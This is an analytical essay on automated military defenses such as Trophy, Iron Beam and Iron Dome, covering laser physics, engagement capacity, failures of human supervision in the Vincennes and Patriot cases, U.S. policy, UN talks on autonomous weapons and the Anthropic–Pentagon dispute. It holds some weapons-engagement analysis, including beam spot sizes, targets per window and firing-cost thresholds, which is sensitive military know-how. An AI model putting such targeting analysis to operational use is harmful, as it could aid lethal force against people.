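Trophy's radars and launchers covered all sides of the tank but not steep angles from above. On October 7, 2023, Hamas drones dropped small munitions onto Merkava tanks, and Israeli crews later put metal screens over their turrets. It is unclear whether Trophy was switched on during those attacks, according to The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones*. In October 2024, Rafael presented an upgrade to protect against attacks from above but declined to say how it works or when it entered service.

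Egozi reports in *AI Supercharges Rafael’s TROPHY Active Protection System* that Rafael has since added artificial intelligence to Trophy's detection, classification and fire control. The AI reportedly shortens the time between detection and interception and helps most against drones and missiles that strike from above. Egozi relies on unnamed sources and quotes no statement from Rafael about the AI, so its role in the firing decision remains uncertain.

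If the account is right, the AI changes how Trophy recognizes a threat but does not take a decision away from the crew, who never approved individual shots. A grenade is fast and flies a predictable path, so speed and trajectory identify it well. A drone can approach slowly, hover and turn, so its path at one moment is a poor guide to whether it will hit the tank. The system therefore has to rely more on its classification software, which must distinguish an attacking drone from a bird or the platoon's own drone. Israeli air defenses have already shot down friendly drones with operators watching, and with Trophy nobody would have time to correct a mistake.

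### Keeping a laser on its target

Iron Beam heats one spot on a rocket, mortar shell or drone until the target fails. Its range is up to 10 km, and it should destroy a target four to five seconds after locking on, according to Greenberg. A rocket flying at 300 m/s covers more than a kilometer in that time, and the beam has to stay on the same spot on the rocket throughout.

Distance makes this harder because a laser beam spreads even in clear air. The smallest possible spot has a diameter of about d = 2.44 λL / D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the opening the beam leaves through. The current version has a 450 mm opening, up from 250 mm, according to Globes' *Rafael unveils three versions of Iron Beam laser system*. Assuming a wavelength of one micrometer, which is typical of such lasers, the spot is about 5 cm wide at 10 km and half that at 5 km. Halving the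 distance puts four times as much power on each square centimeter, so the laser needs less time per target.

Air scatters and bends the laser's light, and Globes reports that cloud and haze reduce its efficiency significantly. To compensate, Rafael's system sends out 100 to 200 narrow beams, detects when one has reached the target and directs others to the same spot. A senior defense official said the laser can work about 90% of the time, according to Ynetnews' *The real cost of Israel's 'Iron Beam' laser*. An enemy can use weather forecasts to time an attack for the other 10%. Iron Beam can save Tamir interceptors on clear days, but Israel still needs enough of them for a heavy attack in cloudy weather.

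Each beam can also engage only one target at a time. If rockets fly straight toward the laser at 400 m/s, they cross its 10 km range in 25 seconds. At five seconds per target, it can destroy at most five of them. Drones flying at 50 m/s take 200 seconds, enough time to destroy 40. Real numbers would be lower because the laser needs time to turn to the next target, but it would still suit drones better than rocket barrages. Rafael chairman Yuval Steinitz told Jewish Insider that poor weather and very large barrages could make lasers less effective.

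Covering the country would take dozens or hundreds of units at tens of millions of dollars each, Ynetnews estimates.

### Delivered but barely used

Before Iron Beam was ready, air defense soldiers used prototype lasers in combat to intercept "scores of enemy threats", according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD, Israeli Air Force, and Rafael Reveal* (2025). These included about 40 Hezbollah drones in the fall of 2024. The ministry announced the handover of the full system on December 28, 2025, in *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025).

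Calling Iron Beam "operational" was premature. War with Iran began two months later, and on March 12 the military acknowledged that it was not using the laser regularly. On May 1 the air force said it needed 14 batteries for the laser to have a significant effect, The Jerusalem Post reported. CTech's *Iron Beam remains unused despite renewed drone threat from Iran and Lebanon* reported early in the war that the military had not activated the system at all.

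A shortage of batteries cannot be the whole explanation. In August a senior defense official said the military had received only one system, which was still not operational, according to Zomer (2026) in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*. Rafael officials told Zomer that it needed adjustments, although Steinitz had expected the process to take several days. The ministry had not ordered more units by then. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* reported strong progress in building additional units and quoted sources who expected fuller integration by the end of 2026. Neither newspaper gives a number of Iron Beam interceptions in 2026, so any account of how crews use it in combat still relies mostly on plans.

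### Who chooses between laser and missile

Iron Beam is meant to work through Iron Dome's battle management system, as it did in tests in June 2026. The Israel Ministry of Defense's announcement of those tests, *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* (2026), does not state who chooses between the laser and an interceptor, or whether an operator approves each laser shot.

Press accounts conflict on whether people or software choose the weapon. Ynetnews wrote at the time of delivery that operators would decide in real time which weapon to use, and Greenberg also says commanders choose. Autonomy Global's *AI-Driven Iron Beam Laser Air Defense Delivered to IDF* reports that algorithms select the weapon based on the target's type, speed, altitude and path. Both could be true if the software recommends a weapon and a soldier confirms it, as Iron Dome's operators did in 2012. This is the most likely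 arrangement because Iron Beam shares Iron Dome's control system, but it is still a guess. Iron Beam may also have an automatic mode for mortar shells, which fly for only a short time.

A laser could, in theory, also let operators choose where a drone falls. Rafael chief executive Yoav Tourgeman told Breaking Defense that a drone would fall toward whichever wing the laser cut. No operator could compare landing places and pick a wing within a few seconds. Commanders could instead mark in advance where wreckage is allowed to fall, much as they now mark protected areas, and leave the aiming to software.

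### When a shot costs almost nothing

Iron Dome does not fire at rockets headed for empty ground, largely because interceptors are expensive and scarce. In a simple model, a shot is worth firing if p × L > c, where p is the chance that the rocket will do damage if left alone, L is the cost of that damage and c is the cost of the shot. If the damage would cost $1 million, a $50,000 Tamir interceptor is worth firing when p exceeds 5%. The threshold for a $5 laser shot is one in 200,000, so on cost alone a crew would fire the laser at nearly everything in range.

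The laser's time is then the scarce resource. While the laser spends five seconds on a rocket headed for a field, another may reach a town. In a barrage, the crew therefore still needs the predicted impact points to decide which rocket to target first. The prediction matters much less when only one rocket is in the air.

Rafael's engineers have suggested going further and destroying rockets before they leave Gaza, which could make sirens unnecessary, according to Ynetnews. That would mean firing soon after launch, when the radar track is short and the predicted impact point is least certain. The decision to fire would depend on whether the object is a rocket and very little on where it will land. Wreckage or live warheads would fall on people in Gaza. Ynetnews cautions that this would take years and a large budget.

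Iron Beam's operators would have more opportunity to intervene than a tank crew with Trophy. The beam takes four or five seconds to heat its target, and switching it off in that time might save a friendly drone. But they would have less reason to intervene than Iron Dome's operators, who can decline a launch to save an interceptor that someone may need later. A laser operator with no other target waiting saves almost nothing by holding fire and takes the blame if the rocket hits a house. The main reason to hesitate would be the fear of hitting a friendly aircraft.

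## Why these systems are cited as accepted automation

Navies and armies have had weapons that can fire at incoming missiles on their own since at least the 1980s, and few people have objected. Analysts and officials therefore cite Iron Dome, Trophy and similar systems as automation that the world already accepts. Some go on to argue that autonomy in other weapons cannot be wrong in itself.

The argument for accepting this automation has four premises: the system attacks munitions, not people; it does one task in a limited area; incoming fire leaves only seconds to respond; and a person supervises the system and can stop it.

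### Who uses the argument

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2015, counted at least 30 countries with supervised systems that can defend ships, bases or vehicles automatically. They were responding to the idea of "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 had introduced in 2013 as a standard for all weapons. Scharre and Horowitz wanted any such standard to start from how people control existing weapons, because otherwise it might condemn systems that militaries had used for decades without controversy.

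Human Rights Watch drew the opposite lesson from the same systems. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, it described Iron Dome and the American Phalanx ship gun as steps toward weapons that would choose human targets, and doubted that an operator with seconds to accept or reject a computer's plan had much control. The two sides largely agreed about how the systems worked but disagreed about whether existing practice should set the standard.

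In their 2017 survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 154 systems with automated targeting. In 50 of them, the software advised a person, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could find and attack targets without a person. Most of those 49 were defensive. The only offensive type known to attack without a person was the loitering weapon, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target.

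The survey also found air defenses with automated functions in at least 89 countries. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) repeats this figure. The figure covers both automatic and semi-automatic systems, so it shows how many countries own them, not how many let them fire by themselves. All these counts are nine years old.

### Testing the premises

The premise about munitions is the most persuasive, because a rocket in flight has nobody aboard and no civilian use. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes a similar point about all objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A missile does not become a civilian object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

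However, the premise describes only the intended target. The computer has only a radar track, and a track wrongly labeled as a missile may be an aircraft with a crew, as when a Tamir interceptor nearly hit an Israeli F-15 in 2021. Even when the system hits the right target, people on the ground can be hurt, for example by debris from a low interception or by a grenade that Trophy sets off beside infantry.

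The narrowness of the task makes mistakes less likely. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition deteriorates rapidly in cluttered surroundings or bad weather. Rockets on ballistic paths are among the easiest targets. But the task has broadened. Iron Dome now has to deal with cruise missiles and drones, and Rafael has adapted Trophy to attacks from above. Each addition makes the targets more varied and the past record less relevant.

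Short warning justifies automatic fire for Trophy, but much less so for Arrow, whose crews have minutes. The premise about time also conflicts with the one about supervision, because having less time strengthens the case for letting the machine fire but limits what a supervisor can do about a wrong shot. A commander is responsible for the decision to switch Trophy on, but that decision is not a judgment about a particular target.

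### The American exemption and the Anthropic dispute

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, turned these premises into a rule. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the January 2023 version, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

Supervised systems are exempt from that review if they select only materiel targets and defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. They must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgment. Weapons that select people as targets do not qualify for the exemption, though the directive does not ban them.

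The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. The original argument is weaker here, because waiting for a human decision may mean losing a ship with no crew but no lives aboard it, so the risk of shooting down someone else's aircraft is harder to justify.

Missile defense also came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough to attack targets without human involvement.

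A defense official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude against a nuclear missile headed for the United States. The official said Amodei answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. Michael later said the company had offered exceptions for particular cases, but that the military could not predict every exception it would need. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

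Michael and Anthropic both treated missile defense as the easy case for automation. Michael used it to argue that a general limit on autonomous weapons was unworkable, while Anthropic pointed to an exception for it as a sign that the limit was narrow. Missile defense looks easy because of the record of software that engineers built and tested to track objects on radar. That record is little evidence of how reliable a general-purpose language model would be, and such a model would need its own testing even for this use.

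### How supervision fails

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending toward them and took it for an F-14 fighter. The captain approved the launch, so the system was operating with a human in the loop.

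Aegis had the correct information, but its display made that information easy to get wrong under pressure, so the crew did not simply overrule a machine that was right. During the engagement, the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant aircraft. Later analysts have suggested that someone who asked for the old number would have seen that other aircraft's data.

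In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot system made the opposite mistake. On March 23, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. With about a minute to decide, the crew believed the computer and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed and that the Patriot's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad. On April 2, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

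A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had been taught to trust it. That way of operating suits a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The task force counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine ballistic missile engagements, or more than 4,500 sorties per engagement.

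When aircraft outnumber missiles this heavily, even a very accurate system makes a noticeable number of wrong engagements. If it mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 20,000, it would do so about twice in 41,000 sorties. Added to nine engagements of real missiles, those two errors would make up 18% of all engagements. The calculation is crude because many sorties never passed near a battery, but it shows why a test of missile recognition alone cannot establish that a system is safe in busy airspace.

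Telling crews to trust the computer more might have saved the passengers in 1988 but would not have helped the Tornado, and telling them to trust it less has the reverse problem. A supervisor can catch both kinds of error only with information that does not depend on the computer's assessment, such as a flight plan or a radio call, and enough time to use it. Iron Dome's crew had neither when the system fired at machine-gun bullets in March 2018.

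### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts examined 28 air defense systems and the incidents in which four systems shot down aircraft, including the Vincennes and Patriot cases. They argue that automation has gradually moved operators from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their account, operators have too little time and understanding to deliberate, and each task delegated to the machine makes delegating the next one look normal. States have thus come to accept a weaker idea of human control without debating it, even as diplomats try to write a stronger one into law.

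They set conditions for control at the moment of firing. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the computer's recommendations and abort. Iron Dome's crews can meet these conditions when only one rocket is in the air. In a large salvo, they probably cannot question each recommendation. A tank crew using Trophy can never do so.

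The accidents show that human operators can be in control in name only, but they do not show how often supervision works. Bode and Watts chose incidents that ended in disaster, and cases in which a crew declines a bad launch are seldom reported. Their other two incidents are less clearly about automation. In 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, and in 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. By Iran's account, the crew had set up its equipment incorrectly and fired without permission. Better automatic identification might have prevented either incident.

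The acceptance has been partly explicit. The United States published its exemption for defensive systems in 2012, before the UN discussions began. But governments have said little about how often crews use automatic modes and how often they reject the computer's advice. Bode and Watts ask states to open that practice to scrutiny, which is a reasonable request whether or not their theory of a falling standard is right.

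A common reply to such criticism is that Iron Dome and Trophy are automatic rather than autonomous. In this view, they apply fixed rules to measurements, so engineers can test what they will do. An autonomous weapon would interpret its surroundings and might act in ways its designers had not foreseen.

The distinction is useful for asking how predictable a weapon is, but it doesn't separate the two groups of weapons neatly. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe autonomy as a machine's ability to do a task without human intervention by using its sensors and programming, which plainly includes Trophy. Fixed rules can also produce unexpected results when the input is unusual. The boundary is also changing. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen called machine learning in weapons experimental because of its unpredictability, but by 2026 there were reports of artificial intelligence in both Arrow and Trophy.

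### Israel's position and the law

Calling a weapon defensive does not exempt it from the law of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Israel has not joined the protocol, but it accepts that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons. In *The Irony of the Iron Dome* (2016), the legal scholars Daphné Richemond-Barak and Ayal Feinberg complained that the debate on military AI had overlooked defensive systems, although these were already in wide use. Shooting down a rocket with no one aboard raises few legal problems in itself. The difficult questions are what else might be hit and whether commanders took enough care to avoid it.

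In remarks submitted to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, Israel defended autonomy in weapons without mentioning Iron Dome or any other air defense system. It argued that existing law was sufficient and that no rule of international law requires "human control" over weapons. It said control might help a military obey the law but was "not an end in and of itself". Israel also objected to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone, without considering the setting in which people use it and the type of human input.

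This claim is broader than the argument from missile defense. If the law does not require human control, Israel needs no exemption for defensive systems, and the same reasoning covers offensive ones. The point about context is sound, since Trophy poses less danger in an empty desert than in a crowded street. But outsiders need to know the context to judge it, and Israel keeps the relevant rules secret.

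### What the UN texts do with defensive systems

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. Yaron (2016), in *5th Review Conference CCW*, praised the convention on Israel's behalf as the only forum that includes all the most relevant actors.

*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), contains a proposed definition of the weapons a future agreement would cover. It includes any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if people set the target's parameters beforehand or the weapon only destroys objects. The draft had no exemption for defensive systems, though it left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Read literally,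 the definition covers Trophy.

The group moved no closer to an exemption in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record shortly before the group adopted its final report that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

Iron Dome's status is less clear. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that, under the wording debated that week, a system falls outside the definition when the people carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The chair explained that choosing a class of targets is not enough if the system then picks targets from that class. Iron Dome would therefore stay inside the definition if its operators marked protected areas and left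 the computer to choose the rockets. An operator who approves the launch at a particular rocket arguably determines the target. But the definition depends on what a system can do, and Iron Dome probably has an automatic mode, whether or not the crew uses it.

A system would not be illegal just because it met the definition. The 2025 draft prohibited weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and called for limits on the others, including on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. Air defenses already operate under many such limits, but some governments still wanted to protect their freedom to use these systems. Italy proposed leaving the exclusion of specific systems to later negotiations. Turkey stated that one of the agreed paragraphs did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person had authorized, including for self-protection.

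The group adopted its report by consensus, but Austria complained of important deletions and late changes, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The review conference ended on November 21, 2026. Its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on such rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for the weaker result.

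### From missiles to people

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Sri Lanka and the Holy See also called for the ban on targeting people during the August session. The ICRC's proposal would leave missile defense largely intact, but the acceptance of missile defense would have no bearing on whether weapons that target people are acceptable.

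The reasons for accepting missile defense support that line. A computer can recognize a rocket by its speed and path, but whether a soldier may be attacked depends on things those measurements don't show, such as whether the soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. These questions do not arise with a rocket. Attacks on people also rarely have to happen within a fraction of a second, and when a gunman does leave so little time, the surrounding street is far more cluttered than the sky.

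Tanks, warships and crewed aircraft are an intermediate case between rockets and people. They are military by nature, so the ICRC would permit autonomous attacks on them, but a successful attack may kill everyone inside. The term "materiel target" therefore covers both a grenade and a tank with a crew of four. Accepting Trophy because nobody is inside the grenades it intercepts does not imply accepting a loitering weapon that searches for and attacks tanks.

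The data that defensive systems collect can also lead to such attacks. Under the plans for Trophy to direct return fire, the target would be the person who fired the grenade, or whoever is standing where it was fired from, instead of the grenade itself.
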